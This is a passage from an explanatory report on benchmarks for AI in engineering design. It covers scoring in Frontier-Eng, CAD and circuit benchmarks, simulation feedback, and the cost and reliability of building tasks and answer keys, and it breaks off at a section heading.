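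Success also varied between attempts. Of the tasks o3 passed at least once in three attempts, it passed 61% all three times. That consistency matters to an engineer who uses a model once per job, but a score based on the best of several attempts doesn't measure it.

Engineers rarely submit their first design, so Guo and colleagues also let four models revise their work. On 71 of the tasks, the researchers gave each model its previous design, with the score and the simulator's log, and asked for a better one. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of these tasks. In the tank example, the log would have shown the 1.7 °C shortfall, a clue that the integral gain was missing. The models still failed the analogue circuit tasks after ten rounds.

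Giving the model a simulator is realistic, but letting it see the examiner's marks is generous, because a designer can't learn from simulating a tank how the client will score it.

### Frontier-Eng and the meaning of a win

*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 47 working but often crude solutions, and the whole task is to improve them repeatedly. The agent edits a solution, usually a program that calculates or controls the design, and a simulator or other checking program reports whether the solution satisfies the hard constraints and gives it a score. The agent uses this feedback to try again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and keeps the best valid solution.

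The tasks range from charging a battery quickly without damaging it to minimising the weight of a steel tower, where a built-in finite element analysis (FEA) program checks the stresses. Many, such as speeding up encryption code or scheduling a factory, involve no physical product. Han and colleagues count three of the 47 tasks as professional physical engineering.

A win means that the agent's best valid score is higher than the starting solution's, by any margin. The figure of 97.9% that Han and colleagues report for the best agent is 46 wins out of 47. One task, the control of a data centre, makes clear how little a win can require. The starting controller postpones no computing jobs, runs the minimum cooling and leaves the battery alone. Chi and colleagues simulate each new controller in four eight-day scenarios and average this score:

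100 × √(0.85 × carbon saving + 0.15 × water saving) − 5 × dropped jobs − 0.5 × overdue jobs

Savings are fractions of the starting controller's emissions and water use, and a scenario cannot score below zero. The starting controller saves nothing and scores zero, so any positive score beats it. A controller that cuts carbon by 1% with no dropped or late jobs scores 9.2.

A controller that saves 20% of both carbon and water but drops two computing jobs in every scenario scores 44.7 − 10 = 34.7. It also beats the starting solution and satisfies the hard constraints, which cover only illegal control actions and program crashes. But an operator who has promised customers that no job will be lost would reject it. A design must meet the client's limits to be acceptable, and comparing it with the starting solution does not test whether it does.

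Almost any capable model can achieve some improvement with enough attempts. Chi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, for 500 rounds and recorded at least one improvement on every task. Most of the gains came in about the first 30 rounds, and later gains became smaller. With a fixed total of 256 attempts, one long run did better than 16 short ones, so a buyer comparing agents should fix both the number of attempts and how agents may divide them into runs.

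For their main comparison, Chi and colleagues ranked the models on each task and averaged the ranks. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 came first of nine models with an average rank of 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63. However, GPT-5.4 came last on all three structural tasks. Ranks don't measure absolute quality, because the best of nine poor designs still ranks first.

A stricter way of scoring the benchmark leaves much more room for improvement. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, set fixed thresholds for gold, silver and bronze, worth 100, 67 and 33 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 39 points on 23 tasks, slightly more than it would have earned with a bronze on every task. Automatically improving its harness raised the average to between 41 and 50, depending on the method. Yu and colleagues gave no credit for a component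 that overlaps with EngDesign, which may have lowered the scores by about four points. Their model and set-up also differ from those behind the 97.9%, so the change in scoring explains only part of the gap. The medals are based on simulator scores, and a client could require a different threshold.

### Deciding whether to use these tests

The strongest argument for these tests is that they provide a lot of evidence for the money. Guo and colleagues' main trials involved about 3,500 attempted designs. If an engineer spent ten minutes on each, grading would take more than 580 hours, and two engineers might disagree. A simulator applies the same rule every time. The leaderboard on Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), the project page for Frontier-Eng, uses only the output of the checking programs, with no judge model. Automatic grading makes it practical to repeat a test whenever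 a supplier changes its model.

A failure is also more informative than a pass. If the question and its answer are sound, a model that cannot size one cable from complete data is unlikely to size 32 from a folder of drawings, but sizing one correctly does not show that it could size all 32. Han and colleagues object that solving such problems gets no real engineering work done, because the full specification fits in the prompt and no one needs the resulting file. This objection applies fully to a firm that designs laboratories, but less to a team that tunes controllers against a trusted simulator, because that team's daily work looks much like the test.

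Neither format tests whether an AI can take responsibility for a design. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) has 57,750 questions and answers in nine fields, up to professional level. Its documentation excludes certifying that a design meets a particular code and taking responsibility for it as a licensed engineer, because these need "context and liability structures that a benchmark cannot supply".

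A buyer who commissions a new set of problems can avoid several of the problems above at modest cost. Two independent methods should agree on each answer before it goes into the answer key, as they did for the 52 standard problems and the 25 harder ones. Some questions should be impossible to answer, and refusing them should earn credit. In design problems, the pass mark should be the limit at which the client would reject the work, and the starting solution should be only a reference.

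## Testing computer-aided design, circuits and simulation

Mechanical engineers deliver most designs as computer-aided design (CAD) files, which contain exact drawings and 3D models. An engineer usually makes a 3D model by drawing outlines on a screen and stretching them into solids. A language model can make the same 3D model by writing code, which many CAD systems also accept.

A grader can run that program and measure the resulting solid, much as the two login tests check a repaired page. CAD is therefore one of the likelier ways for software skill to carry over to physical engineering. But a program that runs without errors can still produce a part that looks right and fails in use.

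### Writing a bracket as code

Suppose an engineer needs an aluminium bracket to hold a lever on a wall. The bracket is L-shaped, 40 mm wide and 6 mm thick. Its upright is 60 mm tall and bolts to the wall through two 6.6 mm holes, 30 mm apart. Its arm sticks out 90 mm and has a 10 mm hole, 80 mm from the upright, for the pin on which the lever turns. The pin puts 300 newtons on the arm, roughly the weight of 30 kg.

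In CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, the two plates need only a few lines:

```python
import cadquery as cq

def build(width=40, thickness=6, arm=90, height=60):
    upright = cq.Workplane().box(thickness, width, height, centered=False)
    shelf = cq.Workplane().box(arm, width, thickness, centered=False)
    shelf = shelf.translate((thickness, 0, height - thickness))
    return upright.union(shelf)
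```

The first `box` is the upright and the second is the arm. `translate` moves the arm to the top of the upright, and `union` then joins the two. A few more lines would cut the holes and save the solid as a STEP file, a standard format that most CAD systems can open.

The names in the `build` line are parameters. An engineer who later needs a stronger bracket can call `build(thickness=8)` instead of redrawing the part, provided the program handles the change correctly.

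### From running code to a working part

Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADENGBENCH*, put eight models through a series of checks on 300 parts, and through a separate test on pairs of parts that fit together. Each model had one attempt per task, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. The models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best of late 2026, so the pass rates matter less than the places where parts drop out. Adding up the results for all eight models gives these totals:

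| Check | Passed | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs and produces a valid solid | 1,030 | 2,400 | 43% |
| The solid meets every stated requirement | 432 | 2,400 | 18% |
| The part survives changes to a parameter | 699 | 2,330 | 30% |
| The model edits an existing part correctly | 1,539 | 2,330 | 66% |
| The part behaves like the reference under load | 593 | 1,726 | 34% |
| The model joins two parts so that they move correctly | 110 | 960 | 11% |

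More than half of the programs failed the first check. A misspelt function name is enough to fail it. Agents can now run their own programs and fix such errors before submitting, so this failure rate is probably a poor guide to current systems.

Many benchmarks compare shapes immediately after running the program. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two overlaid solids share divided by the total volume they cover. Suppose a model's bracket mistakenly has a groove 2 mm wide and 3 mm deep across the underside of the arm where it meets the upright. The groove removes only 240 of the bracket's 35,100 cubic millimetres, so the IoU is 0.993. In a picture taken from above, the model's bracket looks identical to the correct one.

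Singh and colleagues measure dimensions instead of resemblance. Their grader checks the overall size and the number, diameter, depth and position of the holes. It also applies general manufacturing limits, such as walls at least 1 mm thick. Of the 1,030 programs that ran, 58% broke at least one requirement. The bracket with the groove meets every requirement because its outer dimensions and holes are correct and the groove leaves 3 mm of metal.

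For the parameter check, the grader rebuilds the part with several values of one parameter. Only the feature which that parameter controls should change. A bracket program might set the distance between the wall holes to five times the thickness. At a thickness of 6 mm this gives the correct 30 mm, but at 8 mm the holes are 40 mm apart and no longer line up with the wall. One of Gemini 3 Flash's programs had the opposite fault. It produced exactly the same solid for six different sizes of chamfer (a bevelled edge).

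More programs passed the parameter check than met all the requirements, so a program could pass the parameter check without meeting every requirement. For example, a part can have a parameter that works correctly but be missing a hole elsewhere.

Models did much better when they edited an existing part, but a post accompanying *BenchCAD* (2026), another CAD benchmark, called editing the models' weakest area. The difficulty of the edits may explain the difference. Singh and colleagues requested one limited change per part, and for nearly half of the parts the model only had to find a value in the construction history and replace it. Models passed 247 of 248 edits when the history contained a single independent solid, but the pass rate was between 40% and 46% when it involved joining or cutting solids, or several bodies. An average editing score can therefore come mostly from easy edits.

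### Joining parts and loading them

In the assembly test, the model receives two finished parts and has to work out how they connect. For the bracket and the lever's pin, it should pick the inside surface of the 10 mm hole and the outside surface of the pin, then choose a joint that allows only rotation. If the joint also allows sliding, the lever can slip off.

The models' first choice was the right pair of surfaces in 542 of 960 attempts. Only 143 of these also had the right type of joint and the two parts in the right roles, and 110 of those passed checks on the joint's position and motion. Every correctly specified joint moved as it should, so the errors came from identifying and placing the joint.

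This score is probably too low as a measure of workable assemblies, because the grader accepts only joints recorded in the original CAD data, and two flat plates, for example, may fit together in several sensible ways. But the test is lenient in other respects. The joint's position may be wrong by 1% of the part's size, measured corner to corner. For the bracket that is 1.2 mm, far more than a close-fitting pin allows. Collisions between the parts also don't affect the score.

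The bracket with the groove passes the assembly test too, since its pin hole is in the right place. Its fault appears only under load. The bending moment where the arm meets the upright is 300 × 80 = 24,000 newton-millimetres, and for a rectangular plate the stress is

6 × moment ÷ (width × thickness²).

The stress in the correct bracket is 6 × 24,000 ÷ (40 × 6²) = 100 megapascals (MPa). In the grooved bracket, the stress reaches 400 MPa at the groove, where only 3 mm of metal remains. Singh and colleagues assume a metal that begins to bend permanently at 250 MPa and allow half of that, 125 MPa. The correct bracket passes, but the grooved one would bend permanently in use, even though 99.3% of its shape is right.

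Finite element analysis (FEA) does this calculation for shapes too complicated for a formula. The software divides the solid into thousands of small elements and works out how each one deforms. Singh and colleagues run it on both the model's part and the reference part, with the same supports and loads, and compare the results.

The stress measure is the level that 95% of the calculated points stay below. It leaves out the highest 5% because a simulation can show unrealistically high stress at a single sharp corner. This measure could miss the region around the groove because that region is so small. But the grader also compares how far the parts move. A simple beam calculation gives about 1.0 mm at the pin for the correct bracket and 1.5 mm for the faulty one. That is well outside the permitted difference of 25%, so the faulty bracket would still fail.

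A drawback of comparing a part with a reference is that a safe part can fail. An 8 mm bracket would have a stress of only 56 MPa, but it would fail the comparison because it is too strong. A flange in the trials also failed, with a stress of 3.43 MPa at its smallest radius, against 1.15 MPa for the reference. It didn't match the intended design, but both stresses were far below the limit of 125 MPa, so it was in no danger of breaking.

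A finished simulation is also weak evidence that a part is good. Of 1,809 attempts, 554 finished the simulation but had results that broke a limit or differed too much from the reference. Another 573 failed before the simulation began, because the grader could not divide the part into elements or find the surfaces for the supports and loads. The solver failed only five times.

### BenchCAD and its versions

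BenchCAD supplied about half of the parts in Singh and colleagues' benchmark, and AI companies now report its scores for new models. The original version, described in *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts from 106 industrial families. It has four types of task: writing a program from pictures of a part, editing a program, answering questions about pictures, and answering questions about code. BenchCAD's project page lists voxel IoU as the scoring method. The grader, which doesn't use a judge model, divides space into small cubes and counts those that the model's solid and the reference solid share.

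In May 2026, the post on BenchCAD reported that models got the outlines of parts roughly right but lost the threads and rounded edges, which showed the weakness of judging by appearance. Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, reported that scores then rose from just over 20% to 95.9%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, in eight months, which left the test close to saturation.

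Version 2.0 came out on 12 October 2026 with harder tasks. It added parts and assemblies built from engineering drawings, and agents that work with tools in a closed environment (Chen, Xia and Mao, *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, 2026). Version 2.1 followed, and Stevenson's *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (2026) describes its core test as 100 cases in six types of task, including rebuilding parts and assemblies from drawings or rendered views and wiring circuit boards.

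The article also mentions human scorers, which may be a mistake, because version 1.0 used automatic scoring and Chen and colleagues say version 2.0 compares everything with reference geometry.

These are the scores for Anthropic's two most recent Fable models. The first score comes from AnotherWrapper's *BenchCAD (With Tools)* (2026), a leaderboard dated 1 September, and the others come from Stevenson's November article.

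| Model | BenchCAD version | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Before 2.0 | With tools | 84.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 | With tools | 44.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | With tools | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1 | Standard | 75.4% |

The test became much harder between September and November. Fable 5.1's score fell by 40 points when the test version changed, so a score from before October can't serve as a baseline for one from November. The slight drop from the first row to the third therefore doesn't show that Fable got worse.

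The harness also affects the score. Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in the standard one. With good tools, a model can look at its part, notice a mistake and try again. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same tools. The higher score may matter more to a buyer who plans to use Claude Code, but it isn't comparable with a rival's score on the standard harness.

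Only the two middle rows of the table can be soundly compared, because they share the same version and configuration. The score rose from 0.444 to 0.835 in one release, which is a large improvement. But the test measures how well a model reproduces existing designs, so a high score doesn't show that the model could decide how thick a bracket should be.

### Finished shapes and editable models

CAD benchmarks also differ in the file they require. CADGenBench has 81 tasks in making and editing parts, and accepts finished solids from any CAD tool. Contestants produce the files themselves and upload them to the benchmark's server for scoring, so an engineering firm can test the software it already uses. However, an uploaded solid doesn't show how many attempts it took or how much help the model had. Chen and colleagues note that the maintainers review evidence of the method before they mark an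 entry as validated, so a buyer should look for that mark.

Chen and colleagues at gNucleus AI set stricter requirements in their own benchmark. Agents must work in one fixed version of FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, and submit a file with its construction history intact. With that history, the next engineer can change the thickness of a bracket without starting again, which a STEP file alone usually doesn't allow.

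Their geometry score is much stricter than IoU. Volume and surface area each count for 35% of the main part of the score, and measures of how the mass and the types of surface are distributed make up the rest. Poorly aligned faces can then halve the result. Credit for volume falls from full marks at an error of 0.1% to nothing at 1%. The bracket with the groove, which has lost 0.7% of its volume, would get about 0.17 for volume and no more than about 0.62 for geometry overall. But neither this score nor IoU measures strength, and a harmless error of the same size, such as an upright that is slightly too thick, would lower the volume score just as much.

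In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored highest of 13 systems, averaging 61.03% with partial credit over 100 tasks. It averaged 84.66% on the 40 tasks that started from an engineering drawing, which implies an average of about 45% on the 60 tasks that started from text.

The drawing and text tasks differ, so the results don't show that models understand drawings better than words. One text task describes a plate with 86 named dimensions. The grader measures only eight on the finished shape and looks for the other 78 in the sketches and construction steps, so an agent that built the right plate in an unexpected way could lose marks. This grading is reasonable for a firm that will keep editing its designs, but too strict for one that only needs a part to print.

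*CAD-bench* tests whether parts work together. Its 17 tasks range from basic solids to threaded pairs and gear trains. Chen and colleagues describe checks on thread profiles and simulations of moving parts. Testing function directly allows different designs to pass if they do the same job, but 17 tasks is a small sample.

### Simulation as feedback

Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, tested whether agents can change a design that fails in simulation and run the simulation again, as an engineer would. They wrote 50 design briefs from sources such as patents, engineering standards and student competitions. One brief is for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle. Among other requirements, the stress in the tubes must stay below 246.7 MPa, the frame must move no more than 25 mm at the driver's helmet, and it must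 withstand 1.5 times the rollover load without buckling.

The benchmark passes any design that meets the brief's limits, without comparing it to a reference shape. A bracket that is stronger than necessary would therefore pass unless it exceeded a weight limit in the brief.

The agents, which ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made 400 first attempts, and none met every requirement. After one round of feedback from finite element analysis (FEA), one of the 400 revised designs did. More rounds helped considerably. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 spent an average of 68 minutes on each design and met every requirement in nine of the 50 briefs. On average, it met 60.5% of the requirements in a brief, compared with 38.8% in a two-attempt run of about ten minutes.

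As in EngDesign, a design can earn partial credit even if no client could use it. For example, a frame that meets every limit except buckling gets most of the credit but could collapse on the driver.

The feedback listed the requirements the agents had missed and by how much. This is reasonably fair, because the limits were in the brief from the start and an engineer with the same software could get the same figures. Some failures also had little to do with the strength of the design. The agent has to label the surfaces where the supports and loads go, and a wrong label can make the analysis fail even if the part is sound. The bigger risk is that an agent tunes its design to one simulation and misses problems that the simulation leaves out. For example, a simulation that treats the bracket's upright as rigidly fixed would not show that the wall bolts are too weak.

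In these benchmarks the grader sets up most of the simulation. FEABench (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests the separate skill of setting one up from scratch. The model reads a description of a physics or engineering problem and must use COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial simulation program, to calculate the answer. With the best method, 88% of the model's commands were executable.

That figure, from 2025, measures whether the software accepted the commands, not whether the answers were right. Someone simulating the bracket could fix the whole back of the upright in place or only the edges of the two bolt holes. COMSOL would run both versions but give different stresses near the holes. A test of simulation skill therefore needs to check the final value as well, ideally with problems where a common set-up mistake gives a clearly different answer.

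### Circuit boards and chips

Designing electronics involves choosing a circuit and laying it out on a board. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) discusses OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra can produce a complete circuit board in KiCad, a free design program. The model starts from a schematic, which specifies the components and their connections, and works out where the copper tracks should run. Success is therefore evidence of skill in layout, but not in choosing the circuit.

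Software can check a circuit board layout for missing connections and for tracks that are too close together. A board that passes these checks can still overheat or pick up interference, so it matters that Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports on three devices that people built.

Chip design is closer to software. Engineers describe a digital chip in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks like ordinary code. A simulator feeds inputs to the design and checks the outputs, just as tests check a program. A synthesis tool then turns the code into logic gates, and other tools place the gates on the chip and connect them with wires.

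The product of the designer's work is code, but a client will judge it by the circuit it turns into. Three measures matter most:

- Timing is whether signals arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock.
- Power is how much electricity the circuit uses, which also determines how hot it gets.
- Area is how much silicon it occupies, which affects the cost of every chip.

A circuit can pass functional tests and still be too slow to use. The simplest circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers works like addition on paper, passing a carry from each digit to the next. If each step takes 0.1 nanoseconds, the last digit is ready after 3.2 nanoseconds. A clock running at 500 megahertz ticks every 2 nanoseconds, so the answer arrives 1.2 nanoseconds late. Another design works out the carries in parallel and might finish in 1 nanosecond, but it needs more gates. Both designs would pass the same tests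 in a functional simulation that ignores delays. Only the parallel design is usable at 500 megahertz, but both are usable at 250 megahertz, where the simple one is probably the better choice because it is smaller.

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chip company Nvidia, has 783 problems in 13 categories, including writing new code, finding bugs and writing tests. The best models of mid-2025 solved at most 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. That result is too old to describe current models, but the range of tasks is still useful because it includes checking designs, which takes up much of chip designers' time.

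*TuRTLe* (Garcia-Gasulla, Kestor and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It checks that the code is valid and works correctly, then runs it through synthesis and assesses power, performance and area. A buyer should ask for these results separately, because a combined score could hide a missed clock limit if the design saves area, and a chip that misses its timing doesn't work at the speed the client needs.

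Even these measurements are estimates. Power depends on how often signals change, so the result varies with the workload the tester assumes. Timing measured after synthesis doesn't account for exact wire lengths, because the gates haven't been placed yet. A design that narrowly meets its timing limit at that stage can miss it once the layout is complete.

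## Obtaining engineering tasks and correct answers

A benchmark needs realistic tasks and reliable answers to grade against. Programmers produce both in their normal work, and software can collect hundreds of thousands of them. Engineers in physical fields also keep records, but they publish few of them, and the records rarely include a way to check someone else's answer. As a result, most physical engineering benchmarks are either small or somewhat unlike real projects.

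### Collecting software tasks by program

As with SWE-bench, merged pull requests supply the problem, the solution and the tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned such pull requests into 807,693 tasks for training Alibaba's Qwen models. It started with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. Removing very large changes and pull requests without tests, and giving priority to those linked to an issue, left about a million candidates.

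An AI agent then prepared each task. It installed whatever the project needed to run and wrote a script that had to fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. If the script gave the wrong result on either version, the agent tried again. In a trial on a separate set of pull requests, retrying raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%. The model behind the agent also checked each script and rejected any that searched the code for expected words instead of running it.

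Each project's history contains a version known to be wrong and one known to be right, so nobody had to inspect the tasks one by one. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a similar system, which built more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages.

The audits of SWE-bench found that automatic collection also lets in flawed tasks. OpenAI traces many of the flaws to the source material. People write issues and pull requests for colleagues, often during a long discussion, so the description, the code and the tests don't always match. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch, which is much slower. FrontierCode took 40 hours per task.

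### Why engineering records are hard to use

Much engineering material is confidential. A firm that designs a laboratory's power supply usually can't publish its client's floor plans, equipment lists and e-mails. Han and colleagues used no client-confidential files in *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (PLE). Researchers who train AI on engineering designs have the same difficulty. The review *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (2021) called the scarcity of data one of the greatest challenges in data-driven design. *EngiBench: A Framework for Data-Driven Engineering Design Research* (2025), a different project from the question set of the same name, reported that most machine-learning studies in the field still relied on custom datasets, which their owners often kept private.

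Engineers also spread a project over many files. PLE's folders, which imitate real ones, hold 61 files on average, including PDFs, spreadsheets, e-mails and drawings, with old versions beside current ones. A program can retrieve a software repository exactly as it stood before a fix, but it can't easily work out which e-mail led an engineer to move a switchboard, or which of three drawings was current that day. The reasons for a design may not be on file at all, and a benchmark maker who has only the finished drawing has to reconstruct the problem it was meant to solve. *RECALL-MM* (2025) lists missing context, intent and criteria among the weaknesses of several large design datasets.

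Opening or checking some of the designs requires commercial software, so a buyer without the right licences can run only some of the tasks that Guo and colleagues collected.

Technical standards are another obstacle, because designers must follow them and their publishers restrict copying. ISO, the international standards body, also requires buyers to get a separate licence to use its standards for any AI purpose. Its *Terms and conditions of sale* specifically mention evaluating language models, creating datasets and benchmarking. ASTM International's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* prohibits users from entering ASTM's standards, which cover areas such as materials and testing, into any AI tool, and ASTM can suspend the access of customers who do so.

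A recent American case may loosen these restrictions for some documents. ASTM sued UpCodes, a company that posts building codes and standards online, and the appeals court declined to order UpCodes to stop (U.S. Copyright Office, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, 2026). The judges thought that posting standards for free was probably fair use when legislators had made them part of the law. But the ruling is preliminary, and it doesn't cover standards that aren't part of the law or settle whether a benchmark maker may give a standard to a model. ANSI (2026), which coordinates standards in the United States, reported that standards bodies were still discussing licence terms for machine use at a forum in August 2026.

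Benchmark makers can avoid the problem by using documents that anyone may copy, such as US federal design criteria, but this may leave out the standards that matter most to a particular buyer. A firm that works mainly to ISO or ASTM standards should check whether a benchmark includes any of them.

Rejected designs and failures are also scarce. The history of a bug fix always includes the faulty code, but people who compile engineering data often discard the failures. *MiDShip* (2026), a dataset of ship cargo holds, excludes every design for which its program could not generate a CAD model. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023) cites several datasets that keep designs that break the rules, and others that discard them. For failures in use, *RECALL-MM* uses recalls of consumer products, one of the few public records of designs that went wrong.

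A test of engineering judgement needs flawed designs that a competent person might approve by mistake. A program can generate any number of bad designs at random, but it rarely produces ones like that. *GenISys* (2026) combined random choices of structure, hull and operating conditions into 100,000 ship designs. Its software finished evaluating 81,675 of them, and none met all the constraints. The average design broke 32, which makes it easy to reject. Automatic repairs to the better designs produced 117,999 new versions, of which 16,247, or about 14%, met every constraint.

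### Where benchmark makers find tasks

Public CAD collections supply the most material for the least money, and they suit tests of whether an AI model can reproduce or label a shape. They are less representative of professional work. According to *KDH-CAD* (2026), their makers either varied existing CAD models at random or gathered them from novice users. *A Real-World CAD Segmentation Benchmark* (2026) compares such collections with hand-labelled engineering parts and finds that the engineering parts have more varied and complex shapes. A high score on a public collection may therefore be weak evidence of how well an AI model would handle a manufacturer's parts.

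Textbooks and exams are useful sources because they usually come with answers. *EngIntervene* (2026) draws on both, as well as on technical manuals and design guidelines, but the original licences limit how much of this material can be released. Published questions may also be in a model's training data.

Manuals contain realistic diagrams but no questions. *Enginuity* (2026), which used US military repair manuals, had 494 figures for one task. Another task needed experts to write questions and answers, and it had 60 pairs covering 12 diagrams. *MechBench* (2026), a benchmark for machines in which several linked arms move one platform, automated much of the work but still needed experts to choose reliable sources and check that the descriptions of the machines were adequate.

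Student teams can be more willing than companies to share their work. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) traces DesignQA's material to the Formula SAE competition and MIT's racing team. These sources gave the benchmark real requirements, drawings and CAD images, but only for one kind of student car.

None of these sources provides a complete professional assignment. A benchmark maker can pay engineers to write one, or have AI agents build one and pay engineers to check it, and Han and colleagues did both.

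### How Han and colleagues made PLE's tasks

Practising civil, electrical and mechanical engineers did all the work of creating 44 of the 85 tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to create material for AI developers, found and paid them. Each engineer began with a request that a colleague or client might send. In one request, a manager needs a cost estimate for a bond, a financial guarantee that work will be completed. The solver must compare the drainage section of the estimate with the plans, correct the quantities and prices, and write a memo for the manager to sign.

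The engineers then invented a project folder to go with the request. It might contain drawings, calculations, test reports, meeting minutes and superseded revisions. One folder could serve several tasks, so the 44 tasks used only 12 folders. Finally, the engineers wrote a rubric. In the bond task, including the corrected subtotal of $1,303,717.70 in the memo has a weight of 10, while a point of presentation has a weight of 1. Mercor checked each task before delivering it.

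For the other 41 tasks, engineers wrote a brief and AI agents did most of the construction:

1. An engineer filled in a web form with six fields: the situation, the input files, the goal, the constraints, the way to verify an answer and the files to hand over.
2. A Creator agent, running Claude Opus 5, looked for real documents such as federal criteria, public drawings and suppliers' data. It confirmed each licence on the publisher's own page and dropped any source whose licence remained unclear.
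3. The Creator built the project folder, with at least three file formats and some irrelevant or outdated documents. It also wrote the full request, a program to grade the answers and a reference set of finished files.
4. A separate Solver agent, also running Claude Opus 5, usually made three attempts. It had no internet access and could not see the grader or the reference files.
5. If the Solver's average score was too high, the Creator read the record of its work to find out what had made the task easy. It then changed the goal or added constraints, or went back for more documents, and the Solver tried again.
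6. Once the task was hard enough, an independent audit checked the reference answer. An engineer from Mercor then reviewed everything and made the task harder still where possible.

Han and colleagues required the Creator to make tasks difficult through the complexity of the documents rather than through vague instructions or hidden traps in the grading. The solver also had to work out an answer from the materials instead of looking it up.

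| | Written by engineers | Built by agents, checked by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 44 | 41 |
| Project folders | 12 | 41 |
| Average files per task | 63 | 59 |
| Structural engineering tasks | 0 | 10 |
| Average payment to engineers per task | $4,663 | $3,157 |
| Total payment to engineers | $205,172 | $129,437 |

The two totals add up to $334,609, or about $3,940 per task. The agents' tasks cost about a third less in payments, but the actual saving is smaller because the $3,157 covers only checking the tasks and making them harder. It leaves out the agents' computing costs and, apparently, the time engineers spent on the original briefs. Neither figure includes the researchers' own time.

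At this average, paying engineers for a set as large as SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks would cost about $2.9 million. Paying them for a set as large as Chen, Zhang and colleagues' would cost about $3.2 billion. Engineering benchmarks will probably stay small unless agents can do more of the checking.

A company that commissions a private test is in a better position because it already owns real project folders and knows which designs its reviewers rejected. Twenty tasks at the higher rate would cost about $93,000. The company doesn't have to publish the files, but it should check that its contracts allow it to send them to an AI supplier.

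### Tasks selected because a model failed them

PLE included the agents' tasks only if Claude Opus 5 scored below a set limit on them. A low score on these tasks is therefore partly a result of the limit. With a higher limit, the benchmark would have kept easier versions of the same tasks, and the same model would have scored better. A score of 50% on such a benchmark does not mean that AI can do half of an engineer's work.

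Selection also affects comparisons between models. The Creator adjusted the tasks so that Claude Opus 5 would fail them, and another company's model with different weaknesses may do better on them. Newer models from the same company as Opus 5 may share some of its weaknesses. But Opus 5 wrote the requests, which could suit the way Claude models read instructions. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

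Chance has the opposite effect. When Han and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on each task in the same harness, its best and worst scores differed by 15 points on average. If Opus 5 varies as much, some tasks fell below the limit because of unlucky attempts, and Opus 5 would do better on them in a new trial.

Selecting tasks this way serves the useful purpose of delaying saturation. The engineers' 44 tasks did not go through the loop with the Solver, so the score on those tasks alone is a better guide to ordinary assignments. But they are still a small sample of what engineers do and include no structural work.

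A more serious risk is that selecting for difficulty also selects for mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a benchmark maker has 1,000 draft questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers. A model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions. It also answers the other 50 correctly, but the grader marks those answers wrong. If the maker keeps only the questions marked wrong, the benchmark will contain 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the model solved 90% of the sound questions, the share would be 34%.

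One example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, whose makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (±4 points) of the answers. FutureHouse blamed the incentive used to build the benchmark.

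PLE is better protected against errors than a benchmark that simply filters out easy tasks. Its makers redesigned easy tasks instead of discarding them, and the reference files went through an independent audit and a check by an engineer. These checks should catch many errors, but nobody outside the project has measured how many remain.

### Private tasks and outside checks

Han and colleagues are releasing 29 of PLE's 85 tasks and keeping 56 private. As with FrontierCode, this limits contamination, but outsiders can't examine the reference answers for the private tasks. A wrong answer could lower every model's score for years without anyone noticing.

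*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit of physics benchmarks led from Yale University, ran into this problem with CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges. The researchers could not see the official answers or which questions a model had got right, so physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of the challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 32.3%. Graded against the physicists' answers, before they had repaired any questions, it scored 82.6% on those 56.

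Choosing easier challenges can't explain the difference. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 14 remaining challenges, its score on the full 70 would have been 66%. The researchers attribute most of the difference to how the official evaluation judged answers, but they couldn't identify the individual errors without its answer key.

If PLE's 29 public tasks are a random sample, auditing them would give a rough estimate of the share of private tasks that are faulty. The sample is small, so even if the audit found no faults, up to about 10% of tasks of this kind could still be faulty. A stronger check would be to let independent engineers examine the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, so that outsiders could trust the answers without the tasks becoming public.

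### What wrong answers did to physics scores

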